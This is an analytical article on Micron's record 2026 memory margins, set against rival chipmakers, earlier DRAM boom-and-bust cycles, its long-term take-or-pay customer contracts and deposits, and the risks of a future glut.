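In dollars, Micron earned the least of the three big DRAM makers. Samsung's chip division made an operating profit of about $80 billion, and SK hynix made $62.8 billion (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). Micron made $43.8 billion, in a quarter that was a week longer than theirs.

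### The NAND makers

Kioxia and Sandisk make NAND but not DRAM, and their margins rose from a lower base. Kioxia made an operating profit of ¥1.99 trillion on revenue of ¥2.48 trillion in one quarter, according to 金融界's *铠侠第二财季调整后营业利润同比增长2181.1%* (2026). That revenue was more than Kioxia's total for the previous financial year.

Kioxia's production costs, like Micron's, rose much less than its revenue. Figures compiled by Google show revenue rising from ¥448 billion in July–September 2025 to ¥1.77 trillion in April–June 2026, while the cost of goods sold rose from ¥326 billion to ¥387 billion. Gross margin rose from 27% to 78% in three quarters. The 83% in the table assumes that Kioxia's selling and administrative costs stayed near their spring level of ¥72 billion.

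Sandisk's adjusted gross margin was 84.6% in the quarter it reported in August and 85.1% in the next, when revenue reached $11.03 billion, as 박 (2026) reports in *샌디스크, 1Q 매출 378% 급증…데이터센터가 성장 견인*. A year earlier it had been 29.8%. These margins mean that Sandisk sold its memory for 1.4 times what it cost to make a year earlier and 6.7 times by the autumn of 2026. That ratio rose 4.7-fold, slightly more than Micron's, which rose 4.2-fold.

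The two NAND makers share factories in Japan and so have similar production costs, which means their results are not independent evidence. But they sell separately, and neither gained directly from the DRAM shortage.

Sandisk's latest growth depended less on price. Management attributed about 60% of the quarter's revenue growth to volume and 40% to price, according to 凤凰网's *存储涨价推动闪迪业绩暴增* (2026). Revenue grew 23% from the previous quarter, which implies that Sandisk sold roughly 14% more bits at prices about 8% higher. Micron's NAND prices rose about 30% in its own summer quarter, while it sold only 10% more bits.

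Margins at both NAND makers may be levelling off. Sandisk forecast an adjusted gross margin of 84.5–85.5% for the quarter to early January, unchanged at the midpoint. Hsiao (2026), in *Kioxia's AI storage boom faces a test as pricing gains moderate*, describes Kioxia's outlook as nearly flat. Micron's forecast of a small dip is therefore in line with its competitors' forecasts, though its rising HBM sales are a separate reason for the dip.

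### Why Nvidia's margin is a different kind of margin

In the summer of 2026, Micron's gross margin was about 12 percentage points higher than that of Nvidia, which designs AI processors and pays other companies to manufacture them. Investors had treated Nvidia's margin as exceptional for most of the AI boom.

NVIDIA reported a GAAP gross margin of 75.0% for the quarter to July 2026 and 74.8% for the quarter to October, so the choice of quarter hardly affects the comparison. The October margin was only 1.4 points above the 73.4% reported a year earlier, although revenue had doubled.

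Micron's growth came mostly from higher prices per bit, unlike Nvidia's, which came mostly from selling more computing. Nvidia's production costs rose 92%, from about $15 billion to $29 billion, because it sold far more equipment. Micron's rose 15% while its revenue grew 379%.

Nvidia's margin depends on whether customers can find an equally good processor and move their software to it. Micron's customers can already buy equivalent memory from Samsung or SK hynix, so Micron's margin depends much more on those companies also being short of supply. Gluts can still hurt Nvidia, whose gross margin fell to about 44% in the summer of 2022, when demand for graphics cards dropped and it had to write down unsold stock.

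Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to 71–72% in the quarter ending January 2027, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). On forecast revenue of $130 billion, its gross profit would be about $4 billion lower than at a margin of 74.8%. Higher memory prices could be part of the reason, since Nvidia buys HBM, but the early costs of a new generation of processors could have the same effect.

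### Micron's four earlier booms

Micron has sold DRAM since the early 1980s, and the table below covers its four largest cycles since 1995. The 1995 and 2000 figures are averages for whole financial years, so they don't show the best and worst quarters. The later figures are adjusted and cover single quarters.

| Boom | Peak gross margin | Trough gross margin | Time between | Price ÷ cost at peak | Price ÷ cost at trough |
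|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | about 55% (fiscal 1995) | about 10% (fiscal 1998) | 3 years | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 2000 | about 51% (fiscal 2000) | about −4% (fiscal 2002) | 2 years | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 2018 | 61% (quarter to Aug 2018) | 27% (quarter to Nov 2019) | 15 months | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| 2021–22 | 48% (quarter to Sep 2021) | −31% (quarter to Mar 2023) | 18 months | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| **2026** | **87% (quarter to Sep 2026)** | **–** | **–** | **7.7** | **–** |

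The ratio of price to production cost is the best measure of how unusual 2026 is. Micron sold its memory that year for 7.7 times what it cost to make, compared with between 1.9 and 2.6 times in each of the earlier booms.

In 1995, PC sales were growing quickly, and Microsoft's Windows 95, released that August, needed more memory than its predecessor. PC makers stocked up on memory while manufacturers in South Korea, Japan and Taiwan built factories. Demand from Windows buyers fell short of expectations just as the new supply arrived, and the price of a standard DRAM chip dropped by roughly three-quarters during 1996. Micron's net income fell from $844 million in fiscal 1995 to $594 million in fiscal 1996, and by fiscal 1998 it was losing money. Its margins in those years also include a PC business that earned much less than memory.

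Micron started building a large factory in Lehi, Utah, in 1995 but halted the project in early 1996. The site did not produce memory in volume until 2007, when a joint venture with Intel began making NAND there.

Before the 2000 boom, manufacturers had cut back after the previous slump. Internet companies and PC buyers then began spending heavily, and an earthquake in Taiwan in September 1999 added to fears of shortages. The boom ended when the dot-com bubble burst and PC sales shrank. Worldwide DRAM revenue fell by about 60% in 2001. Micron earned about $1.5 billion in fiscal 2000, then lost about $2.8 billion over the next three years.

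**2018.** Cloud companies were building data centres, phones held more memory, and memory makers were struggling to get more bits from each wafer. Micron earned $4.3 billion in the quarter to August 2018, about a ninth of what it earned in the record quarter of 2026. Cloud companies then paused purchases and used up their stock, while phone sales weakened. The resulting bust was the mildest of the four, and Micron stayed profitable throughout.

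In the 2021–22 cycle, people bought PCs to work and study at home during the pandemic, and shortages of many kinds of chip led manufacturers to hold extra stock. Inflation and the end of lockdowns cut demand in 2022, so PC and phone makers used up their stocks instead of ordering more. Micron's adjusted gross margin was still 47% in the quarter to early June 2022, then fell to 40%, 23% and −31% in the next three quarters.

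### The losses of 2023

Part of Micron's −31% gross margin came from an accounting rule that requires companies to value unsold goods at their cost or likely selling price, whichever is lower. Micron cut the value of its inventory by $1.43 billion in that quarter and another $0.4 billion in the next. Without the first write-down, its gross margin would have been about 7%.

Write-downs also make later profits look better. Suppose a company makes a chip for $10, writes it down to $6 and later sells it for $7. It records a loss of $4 in the first period and a profit of $1 in the second, although it lost $3 overall. This effect added nearly $1 billion to Micron's reported gross profit in fiscal 2024. Without it, the company's adjusted gross margin that year would have been about 20% instead of 23.7%.

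Micron lost $5.8 billion in fiscal 2023. SK hynix had an operating loss of 1.8 trillion won in July–September 2023, according to *Nvidia supplier SK Hynix posts record profit*, a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post. Samsung's memory business was also still losing money that quarter, according to the company's announcement on TechPowerUp. SK hynix's July–September operating profit was 7 trillion won in 2024, 11.4 trillion in 2025 and 83.3 trillion in 2026.

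The slump in NAND lasted longer. In a single quarter in early 2025, Sandisk lost $1.93 billion on revenue of $1.70 billion, according to Earnings Whispers' *Sandisk Reports Fiscal Third Quarter 2025 Financial Results*. Its ordinary business lost only a little money, because all but $0.1 billion of the loss came from writing down goodwill, the amount a company has paid for acquisitions above the value of their identifiable assets. Eighteen months later, Sandisk's quarterly revenue was more than six times as high.

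Micron recovered gradually at first. It reported an adjusted gross margin of 36.5% in the summer of 2024, about 39% over the next three quarters and 45.7% in the summer of 2025. The 2026 surge therefore started from a margin already close to the peak of the 2021–22 boom.

### How a boom turns into a glut

High prices lead every memory maker to invest at about the same time. Each company would do well if it were the only one expanding, but none can tell how much demand will be left once all the new factories open. Prices stay high during the years it takes to build them, which encourages still more projects.

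Buyers' stockpiling makes the swing larger. In the made-up example below, buyers use 100 units of memory every quarter. They add to their stocks for two quarters and then run them down just as a new factory opens.

| Quarter | Memory used | Change in buyers' stocks | Purchases | Output | Unsold output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | +10 | 110 | 110 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | +10 | 110 | 110 | 0 |
| 3 | 100 | −10 | 90 | 120 | 30 |
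| 4 | 100 | −10 | 90 | 120 | 30 |

Purchases fall 18% even though nobody uses less memory. After two quarters, makers hold 60 unsold units, half a quarter's output. A maker watching its orders in the second quarter would have seen strong demand and no warning of the fall.

Prices then drop sharply, just as they rose sharply, because buyers need much the same amount of memory whatever it costs. Makers have to cut prices a long way to find new uses for the surplus while competing for the same customers.

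Memory prices can fall below production cost because much of that cost is depreciation, which reduces profit without using cash. Micron's net income in fiscal 2024 was only $0.8 billion after $7.8 billion of depreciation and similar charges, but its operations brought in $8.5 billion of cash. A company in that position can keep its factories running at a small accounting loss.

Micron spent $8.4 billion on plant and equipment that year, nearly all the cash its operations produced, which left little for further expansion. Memory makers cut their investment plans in a slump, and the next shortage begins when demand eventually catches up with their existing factories.

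By this pattern, the investment phase was well under way in 2026, but much of the new supply was still to come. Micron spent more on plant and equipment in the first nine months of fiscal 2026 than in all of fiscal 2025, but this spending fell from 42% to 25% of revenue because revenue grew faster than companies could build factories.

### What is different in 2026

The margin is higher than in any of the earlier booms. For every dollar Micron spent on production, it made a gross profit of $1.60 at the 2018 peak and $6.70 in the record quarter. This also gives companies a stronger reason to expand. A factory that would have taken many years to pay for itself at 2018 prices could do so much sooner at 2026 prices, if it opened before prices fell.

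Demand now comes mainly from AI data centres. PC buyers drove the booms of 1995 and 2000, and many of them could keep an old machine for another year. AI companies have more to lose by leaving expensive processors without memory. But cloud companies were also the new source of demand in 2018, when many analysts and executives expected data centres to make the market less dependent on PCs and phones. That happened, but the market still fell when a few large customers stopped buying at once. In 2026, memory makers rely on some of the same customers for a larger share of their sales.

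HBM is a more genuine difference from past cycles. It existed in 2018 but used very little of the industry's capacity, and nothing in earlier booms reduced the supply of ordinary memory to a comparable extent. The effect would reverse if HBM orders fell, because makers could switch wafers from HBM back to ordinary DRAM and get about three times as many bits from each one.

About twenty companies made DRAM in the 1990s, but many left the business or merged after the busts. Germany's Qimonda became insolvent in 2009 and Japan's Elpida in 2012, and Micron bought Elpida the following year. With three companies making nearly all the world's DRAM, it seemed reasonable to expect more cautious investment and steadier prices.

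That argument was already common in 2018, before the same three companies went through the busts of 2019 and 2023. Having fewer producers may have made the 2019 bust milder, but it did not prevent the 2023 bust, which was Micron's worst in at least two decades. The number of significant producers is also rising again. China's CXMT, which had barely begun production in 2018, had 9% of DRAM revenue by the third quarter of 2026.

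Micron also had long-term contracts before its last downturn. In September 2021 it said that more than three-quarters of its revenue came from annual agreements on volume, up from about a tenth five years earlier. In May 2022 it announced a three-year agreement with a large customer that was also meant to make prices more stable. Within a year, its gross margin was below zero. Most of the agreements had left prices open to negotiation, and customers with full warehouses had a strong incentive to renegotiate the volumes. Micron's 2026 contracts run for several years and, unlike the annual agreements of 2021, set minimum prices for some of its output.

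## Reading the long-term customer contracts and deposits

Micron calls its multi-year supply contracts strategic customer agreements. It had signed 16 by 24 June 2026 and 26 by the end of September. According to Evertiq, Micron estimates that the 26 agreements will account for more than 35% of its revenue through 2030, and customers have backed them with $32 billion of financial commitments, mostly cash deposits.

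### How an agreement works

The customer commits to buy a specific volume of memory, and Micron commits to supply it. Most agreements run for five years, from 2026 to the end of 2030, while those with automotive customers generally run for three. The agreements are take-or-pay, so the customer must pay for its committed volume even if it no longer wants the chips.

In the June earnings call that AllMind transcribed, Mehrotra said the largest agreements generally have a floor price and a ceiling price. For existing products, the ceiling is the market price in the second calendar quarter of 2026. Some other agreements have a fixed price, and others have no price terms, so the customer must buy an agreed volume at the market price. Mehrotra said these two types made up a modest part of the revenue under contract.

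Suppose a customer has committed to buy 100 units a quarter, with a floor price of $5 per unit and a ceiling of $10, and each unit costs Micron $1.50 to make.

| Market price | Contract price | Customer pays | Cost at the market price | Micron's gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $14 (above the ceiling) | $10 | $1,000 | $1,400 | 85% |
| $8 (between the limits) | $8 | $800 | $800 | 81% |
| $3 (below the floor) | $5 | $500 | $300 | 70% |

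At a market price of $14, the contract saves the customer $400. At $3, it costs the customer an extra $200 and keeps Micron's margin at 70% instead of 50%. If the customer needs only 60 units that quarter, it still owes $500, while a competitor without a contract could buy 60 units for $180.

In late 2026 the price ceiling mattered more than the floor. TrendForce's forecasts imply that contract prices for conventional DRAM rose about 30% between the second and fourth quarters, so a customer with a ceiling at the second-quarter price would have been paying about 23% less than the market by the end of the year. Micron was giving up revenue during the shortage in return for protection against low prices afterwards.

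The prices of future products are still negotiable despite the ceiling. Mehrotra said newer types of memory, such as DDR6 and later generations of HBM, would cost more per bit to make, and that the agreements let Micron negotiate a premium for them. By 2029 such products could make up much of what customers buy, so a good deal of the pricing is not yet set.

### From a quarter of revenue to more than a third

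In June, Quartr's *Micron Technology (MU) Q3 2026 Post Call earnings summary* (2026) described the 16 signed agreements as "covering up to half of future revenue". September's figure was more than 35%, which would suggest that coverage shrank while the number of agreements grew.

Coverage increased. Mehrotra's "approximately half or more" referred to all the agreements Micron planned to sign. The 16 it had already signed covered roughly 20% of its DRAM volume and a third of its NAND volume, or about 25% of its revenue over the period.

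| | 16 agreements, June | 26 agreements, September | All planned agreements, as of June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Micron's revenue | about 25% | more than 35% | about half or more |
| Remaining performance obligations | about $100bn | about $150bn | – |
| Deposits and other commitments | $22bn | $32bn | "substantially higher" |

A third figure from June, 40%, also caused confusion. It was the share of revenue that Micron expected to have under fixed prices or price ceilings once it had signed all the planned contracts. Those contracts were planned to cover half of its revenue, and the rest of that half would have committed volumes but no fixed prices or ceilings.

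All these percentages depend on Micron's own forecast of its revenue through 2030. If market prices fell, the contracts' share would rise even if Micron signed no new ones, because their floor prices would keep contract revenue from falling as much as revenue from Micron's other sales.

### What the $150 billion counts

Micron put its remaining performance obligations at about $150 billion in September. Under US accounting rules, this is contracted revenue that Micron has not yet earned by delivering the chips.

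The total includes only agreements with a fixed or minimum price. Without one, accountants have no guaranteed price to multiply by the volume, so even a billion-dollar contract to buy memory at market prices adds nothing. In June, 14 of the 16 agreements qualified.

For qualifying agreements, Micron multiplies the minimum committed volume by the minimum price. The made-up contract above would count as $500 a quarter even while the customer was paying $1,000. In Micron's *MU 3Q26 transcript* (2026), Murphy called the estimates "inherently conservative" and expected actual revenue to be well above them.

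The $100 billion that Murphy gave on the 24 June call included agreements signed after the quarter closed on 28 May. At the close, the total was just over $5 billion, of which Micron expected to deliver about $1.8 billion within a year. September's $150 billion is about thirty times the total in the May accounts, but Micron had already announced most of the increase in June.

The $150 billion spread evenly to the end of 2030 is about $35 billion a year. Micron's revenue in the record quarter was running at about $200 billion a year, so the guaranteed minimum is about 17% of that. UBS analyst Timothy Arcuri made a similar calculation on the June call. He got about $20 billion a year and said this was far below Micron's current revenue.

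Micron has not said what its floor prices are, but its other figures allow a rough estimate:

- **An upper limit.** At spring 2026 prices and volumes, 20% of Micron's DRAM and a third of its NAND would bring in about $38 billion a year. The same share at minimum prices was worth about $22 billion a year in June, or 58% as much. Micron's output should grow over the term, which would make the true floor lower than 58% of the spring price.
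- **A lower limit.** Mehrotra said the gross margin at the floor would be well above the peak of any past cycle. The 2018 peak was 61%. At spring 2026 costs, Micron would need about 39% of its spring price to earn that.

The floor is therefore probably around half the spring price, which would give a gross margin of about 70%. The contracts do not guarantee that margin, because they fix prices but not costs. Mehrotra expects the average cost of a DRAM bit to rise as Micron opens new factories and makes more complex products. If costs rose 20% and the floor did not change, the margin would be 64%.

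### Where the deposits appear in the accounts

The $32 billion consists of cash deposits and letters of credit, which are banks' promises to pay if the customer does not. In June, the total was $22 billion, of which about $18 billion was to be cash. Murphy said on the call that only about $500 million of the cash had arrived by the end of May and that he expected another $10 billion or so over the summer, although Fortune reported in June that Micron had already collected the $18 billion.

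Micron received $12.3 billion in customer deposits in the record quarter. Its long-term customer contract liabilities rose by the same amount, from $0.57 billion to $12.90 billion, according to 财联社. The deposits are liabilities because Micron expects to return them.

News reports left it unclear whether the deposits had inflated Micron's cash-flow figures. A cash-flow statement reports the cash a company gets by running its business (operating cash flow) separately from the cash it raises from or returns to lenders and shareholders (financing cash flow). Micron's adjusted free cash flow of $33.20 billion in the record quarter was its operating cash flow of $43.97 billion minus $10.77 billion of net capital spending. If the deposits were in operating cash flow, more than a third of the free cash flow would be money Micron owes to customers.

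Murphy said in June that the deposits would appear under financing and would not affect free cash flow. The small deposits received by May are consistent with this, as Micron's accounts list $583 million of "other" financing inflows for the nine months. The change in Micron's cash balance over the summer is a stronger check.

| | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Cash and investments, 28 May | 30.2 |
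| Adjusted free cash flow | +33.2 |
| Reduction in debt | −0.5 |
| Dividend | −0.2 |
| **Expected balance if free cash flow already includes the deposits** | **62.7** |
| Customer deposits | +12.3 |
| **Expected balance if the deposits are separate** | **75.0** |
| **Reported balance, 3 September** | **73.5** |

Micron ended the quarter with almost $11 billion more than its free cash flow accounts for, so the deposits must have come in separately. Share buybacks and tax paid on employees' shares could make up the remaining $1.5 billion. The reported $44.0 billion and $33.2 billion therefore both exclude the deposits. Adding the deposits to free cash flow would have given $45.5 billion.

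Operating cash flow beat analysts' forecasts by $10.1 billion. If Micron recorded the customer deposits as financing cash flow, they can't have caused this surprise, although they are similar in size. Higher-than-expected operating profit explains about $1.9 billion of it. Most of the rest was probably timing, such as customers paying their bills sooner or Micron paying its own later.

### Returning the money

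Micron holds the deposits while it delivers the committed memory and the customers pay for it, then returns them, mostly in the second half of the contract term. For a five-year agreement, that means from about the middle of 2028. The repayments will also count as financing cash flows, so free cash flow will not include them either.

Until then, Micron can use the cash as it likes, including to build factories. On 3 September it had about $55 billion in cash and investments after subtracting debt and the $12.9 billion it owed to customers. The difference between the cash it holds and the cash it owes customers will matter more as Micron raises its payouts to shareholders. It plans to increase them from 9 December 2026 and eventually to return all its excess cash, mainly by buying back shares (Micron, 2026). Murphy said the company would keep enough to repay the deposits.

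It is less clear who keeps a deposit if a customer breaks its contract. Fortune says the customer loses it. Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley asked Murphy whether the cash worked like collateral that Micron could claim after a cancellation. Murphy described it as a separate sign of commitment to a binding take-or-pay agreement, "not a prepayment." He did not say who would keep the money if a customer canceled.

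### Whether the contracts would survive a glut

Micron's 2021 annual volume agreements did not protect it from the 2023 slump, and the three-year agreement it announced in 2022 did not change how it did most of its business. In *Revenue and Customer Contract Liabilities*, a note to its fiscal 2025 accounts, Micron described substantially all its customer contracts as short-term, with payment due soon after delivery.

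Those agreements mostly lacked a price floor and a deposit, so they are a weak test of the new ones. A closer parallel is polysilicon, the purified silicon used in solar panels. During a shortage in the 2000s, solar companies signed long take-or-pay contracts at fixed prices and paid part of the price in advance. The spot price then fell from more than $400 a kilogram in 2008 to less than $20 in 2012. Many suppliers agreed to renegotiate, but the US producer Hemlock did not. It sued a subsidiary of the German company SolarWorld, and in 2016 a US court awarded it almost $800 million. Although the contract was enforceable, the subsidiary could not afford to honour it, and SolarWorld filed for insolvency the following year.

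Suppliers may also choose not to enforce a contract. In 2021 the US chipmaker Microchip gave priority to customers that placed a year's worth of orders they could not cancel. When demand weakened in 2023, it let customers postpone deliveries anyway. A supplier that expects to sell to the same buyers for decades has good reason to be lenient, and Micron would face the same choice with its largest customers.

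The deposits give customers a limited incentive to stay in their contracts. The $32 billion of commitments is about 21% of the $150 billion minimum. Suppose a customer still has to buy $100 of memory at the floor price and has put up $21. If the market price is 10% below the floor, leaving saves the customer $10 but costs it the $21. If the market price is 40% below the floor, leaving saves $40 for the same $21. If the deposit were the only penalty, customers would have a reason to leave once the market price was more than about a fifth below the floor.

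If the floor is half the spring 2026 price, prices would reach that point after falling about 60%. DRAM prices fell further in 1996. Beyond that, Micron would depend on its right to sue for the rest of the money and on customers' fear of being short of memory again.

Micron responds that these contracts are a new kind of agreement. Murphy stressed that they bind customers to volumes and that the reported minimum is contractually enforceable. He also argued that both sides benefit, because customers get assured supply and Micron can invest in factories with more confidence. That argument is persuasive while memory is scarce. In a glut, assured supply would be worth much less to customers, and the penalties would be their main reason to stay.

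### Dependence on a few AI buyers

The 16 agreements signed by June were with four very large customers, three medium-sized ones and nine smaller ones in the car industry. Nearly all the value is in the agreements with the larger companies. The agreements in place at the end of May, which included some of the small automotive ones, were worth just over $5 billion at minimum prices. Those Micron signed in the next four weeks added about $95 billion.

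Fortune describes the four largest customers as hyperscalers, the companies that run the biggest cloud data centres. Micron has been vaguer. When Vivek Arya of Bank of America asked how many of the larger agreements were for data centres, Mehrotra said they covered data centres, consumer devices and cars. If Fortune is right, these customers are far richer than SolarWorld was and could probably afford to honour a bad contract.

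But these customers would probably all want relief at the same time. Four cloud companies that are all building AI data centres would probably cut back together, whereas a car company and a cloud company might run into trouble in different years. Micron would then be asking its largest customers to pay above-market prices just as prices were falling on the rest of its sales, which have no price floor.

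Micron told analysts in June that it values a diverse customer base, and that its two units outside the data centre brought in almost 40% of its revenue. By the record quarter, their share had fallen to 37%. These units also protect Micron from a drop in AI demand less than their share suggests, because AI demand had pushed up the prices that phone and car makers were paying. If AI companies bought less, memory makers would have more chips to sell to everyone else, and those prices would fall too.

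## Judging how long the margin can last

Neither Micron nor the main price forecasters expected memory prices to fall in 2027. The outlook is much less certain for 2028 and 2029, when several large new factories are due to start production.

### Micron's forecast

On 30 September Mehrotra said that memory supply would be "much tighter" in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, Swain reports. Micron expected the industry's DRAM bit shipments to grow by a low-20s percentage in both years, slightly less than the mid-20s it expected for 2026, according to Evertiq. NAND growth would instead rise from the low 20s in 2026 to the mid-20s in 2027 and 2028, with supply still short, according to 鲍's transcript.

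If DRAM shipments grew 22% a year, the industry would ship 49% more in 2028 than in 2026. The market would be tighter by then only if the amount customers want at a given price grew by more than 49%.

Mehrotra gave no date for supply and demand to balance. In June, according to AllMind, he had expected tight conditions to last beyond 2027 and supply to improve gradually in 2028. *Micron says AI memory shortage will outlast 2027* (Li, 2026) reports that Micron blamed the slow growth of supply on lasting limits to new capacity. Those limits had not obviously worsened by September, and Micron had even raised its estimate of how many bits the industry would ship in 2026. The change since June was in demand, as customers had asked for more memory.

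Double ordering makes customers' requests for memory weaker evidence than orders backed by deposits. Micron also had a reason to stress scarcity, because most of its talks with customers were by then about supply for 2028.

Micron CEO Sanjay Mehrotra expected "an even stronger fiscal 2027", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Micron CEO bets fiscal 2027 tops a record 2026, raises capital spending* (2026). That is easy to achieve, at least for revenue. If Micron takes in the $61.5 billion it forecast for the first quarter, the other three quarters need to average only $23.9 billion, 61% less, to beat fiscal 2026's record.

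Murphy's statement that the first quarter would have the lowest gross margin of the year is much bolder, because it can be true only if prices don't fall seriously before September 2027.

### New factories

Micron's dates below come from Evertiq and 鲍. The other companies announced their plans, or the press reported them, between September 2025 and January 2026. Those plans may have changed since, because the shortage gave every maker a reason to hurry.

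| Maker | Site | Product | Planned start |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | Yongin, South Korea | DRAM | cleanroom opens February 2027 |
| Micron | Tongluo, Taiwan | DRAM | significant shipments mid-2027 |
| Micron | Idaho, first factory | DRAM | mid-2027 |
| YMTC | Wuhan, China, third factory | NAND | 2027 |
| Samsung | Pyeongtaek, South Korea, fifth line | DRAM | 2028 |
| Micron | Japan, expansion | DRAM | second half of 2028 |
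| Micron | Singapore | NAND | second half of 2028 |
| Micron | Idaho, second factory | DRAM | late 2028 |
| Micron | New York, first factory | DRAM | 2030 |

A new factory produces few wafers at first. Mehrotra said output becomes significant a few quarters later, which would be early 2028 for the first Idaho factory and the second half of 2029 for the second. The Japanese expansion will mainly help Micron move to denser chip designs, so it will add fewer wafers than its size suggests.

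Samsung's new line and three of Micron's projects are all due to start in 2028, so much of their output would reach customers in 2029. Micron's forecast of a tight market stops at 2028. Given these dates, 2029 looks like the first year in which new factories could cause a glut even if demand doesn't fall.

CXMT, the largest Chinese DRAM maker, filed in December 2025 to raise 29.5 billion yuan (about $4.2 billion) through a share sale in Shanghai to pay for production lines and new technology. Micron plans to spend about that much every month. US export controls restrict the equipment that CXMT and YMTC, China's main NAND maker, can buy. But Chinese companies can expand with state support when a purely commercial firm would stop, so their output is the hardest part of future supply to predict.

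Micron planned capital spending of about $11.5 billion in fiscal Q1 2027 and $25 billion in the first half of the year. Spending would be higher in the second half, with most of the increase going to buildings rather than machines, according to 钛媒体's *美光科技：2027财年上半年资本支出约为250亿美元，下半年将更高*. The full-year total would therefore exceed $50 billion, compared with roughly $30 billion in fiscal 2026. *Micron commits $250 billion to US chip buildout* (Chen, 2026) reports that Micron raised its US investment plan in July to more than $250 billion through 2035.

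Micron can put up a factory building now and decide later how quickly to install the machines that make the chips. Its construction spending is therefore a poor guide to how much memory it will sell in 2028, and its orders for machines will be a better one.

Micron's planned spending for fiscal Q1 is 19% of forecast revenue, about the same share as in the record quarter. The buildings under construction would cost the same even if revenue fell.

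### Price forecasts for 2027

In November TrendForce expected conventional DRAM prices to rise 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3–8% in the second and 0–5% in each of the last two, according to EconoTimes. Compounded, those increases would leave prices 8–31% higher at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026. Counterpoint expected small increases through the first quarter and stable prices from about the middle of the year.

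These forecasts are hard to reconcile with Micron's, because prices would normally keep rising quickly if memory became much scarcer in 2027. Prices might still level off because long-term contracts cap them, or because phone and PC makers cannot pay more. The forecasters may also expect less of a shortage than Micron does.

Forecasts this far ahead deserve little trust, whether optimistic or pessimistic. TrendForce raised its forecast for late 2025 twice. Its 2027 price forecast for HBM4 ranges from $3 to $5.50 per gigabit, or about $860 to $1,580 for a 36-gigabyte stack.

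### The case for a lasting shortage

Customers have committed to buy more than 75% of Micron's 2027 output. They have also put up $32 billion in deposits and guarantees, which they would be unlikely to do if they expected plenty of cheap memory within a year. Some want supply beyond 2030, and Micron has signed agreements that run into 2031.

Such commitments can make the shortage worse for buyers without them. Suppose memory makers produced 100 units in 2026 and had promised half of them to customers. In 2027 they produce 122 units, 22% more, but have promised 75% of them, or about 92. That leaves about 30 units for other buyers, 40% fewer than the 50 available in 2026.

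Gerry Chen, general manager of the Taiwanese module maker Team Group, said memory makers were tightening supply to companies like his, according to *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027* (Han, 2026). Han expected long-term agreements to worsen the imbalance in 2027. Buyers like Team Group would notice tighter supply first. But Chen is not a neutral source, because Team Group also holds stocks of memory that gain value when prices rise.

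The slow pace of construction is stronger evidence because it does not depend on anyone's opinion of AI. A company that decided in late 2026 to build a factory on an empty site could hardly get useful output from it before 2029.

### What could bring prices down

**Cuts in AI spending.** TrendForce expected the big cloud companies' capital spending to grow another 50% in 2027, with memory's share rising from 47% to 68%. For every $100 they spent in 2025, they would spend $297 in 2027, $202 of it on memory. That would leave $95 for processors, buildings and everything else, about 10% less than in 2026. Cloud companies may not accept that for long, since they can't use the memory without processors.

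Memory prices could come under pressure even if spending doesn't fall. TrendForce's estimates put DRAM prices in late 2026 about 27% above the year's average. If supply grows 22% and cloud companies buy the same share of it at those prices, their memory bill rises by about 55%, from $93 to $145. Adding the $95 for everything else gives $240, 21% more than they spent in 2026. On these rough figures, cloud budgets have to grow by about a fifth in 2027 to hold prices at their late-2026 level.

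AI companies have a strong reason to keep buying memory for data centres already under construction, because their expensive processors would sit idle without it. TrendForce forecasts 50% growth, well above the 21% needed. But companies can still postpone their next data centres, and they have more reason to do so as memory makes up a growing share of the cost.

AI companies can reduce the memory their software needs by compressing the KV cache, which stores the intermediate results of a conversation. TurboQuant, a method published in 2025 by researchers at Google and elsewhere, stores each number in the cache in about 3.5 bits instead of the usual 16, with no measurable loss of quality in their tests. If the cache takes up 30% of a system's memory, this would cut the total needed by 23%.

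Operators may use the memory freed by memory-saving methods to serve more people or allow longer conversations, in which case they would buy just as much. That is roughly what happened in 2026, when demand surged even though such methods already existed. It might not happen again if the number of users grew more slowly.

High prices have already driven some buyers out of the phone and PC markets, and businesses are under the same pressure. Neil Shah of Counterpoint told Swain that companies' technology chiefs would have to choose carefully which equipment to upgrade and which to keep longer. IDC expected the average PC price to rise 17% in 2026.

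So far memory makers have been able to sell data centres the chips that phone and PC makers aren't buying. Weak phone and PC sales would hurt memory makers much more if data-centre demand slowed as well. Cheaper memory would then limit the damage by bringing back the budget phones and delayed PC upgrades that high prices had ruled out.

Supply can arrive earlier than expected. Memory makers got more output in 2026 than Micron had expected, and no major new factory accounted for the difference. SK hynix moved its Yongin opening forward by three months. Micron is preparing the cleanroom at its Singapore HBM packaging plant ahead of schedule, and it plans to start volume production of its next DRAM and NAND designs in the second half of 2027.

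A few extra percentage points of supply did not stop prices from rising in 2026, because demand grew faster. In a balanced market, they could matter a great deal. If supply were 10% larger than buyers want at the current price, the price would fall by 61% with a price elasticity of demand of 0.1, but by only 17% with an elasticity of 0.5.

A memory surplus of about 10% could appear even while demand is growing, for example if supply grew 22% in a year and demand grew 11%. Micron's unfilled orders would absorb some of the surplus, but outsiders can't tell how many of those orders are real.

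Micron's margins will probably stay high through most of 2027, because new factories cannot add much supply by then and customers have already committed to buying most of its output. The main risk is a sudden cut in AI budgets. Beyond 2028, continued high margins depend on demand growing faster than supply, even as the industry invests more than ever before.

### What a fall would do to Micron's profit

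The hypothetical below starts from $100 of revenue at the record gross margin of 87%. It assumes 35% of revenue is under long-term contract and volumes and costs do not change. In the main case, contract prices fall 20% and other prices fall 60%.

| | Record quarter, per $100 of revenue | Contracts down 20%, rest down 60% | Contracts down 50%, rest down 60% | Everything down 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
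| Contract revenue | $35 | $28 | $17.50 | $14 |
| Other revenue | $65 | $26 | $26 | $26 |
| **Total revenue** | **$100** | **$54** | **$43.50** | **$40** |
| Production costs | $13 | $13 | $13 | $13 |
| **Gross profit** | **$87** | **$41** | **$30.50** | **$27** |
| Gross margin | 87% | 76% | 70% | 68% |
| Change in gross profit | – | −53% | −65% | −69% |

In the main case, Micron's gross margin drops to about 76%, still higher than in any boom before 2026, but its gross profit falls by 53%. Applied to the record quarter, that fall would cut gross profit from $47.2 billion to about $22.2 billion.

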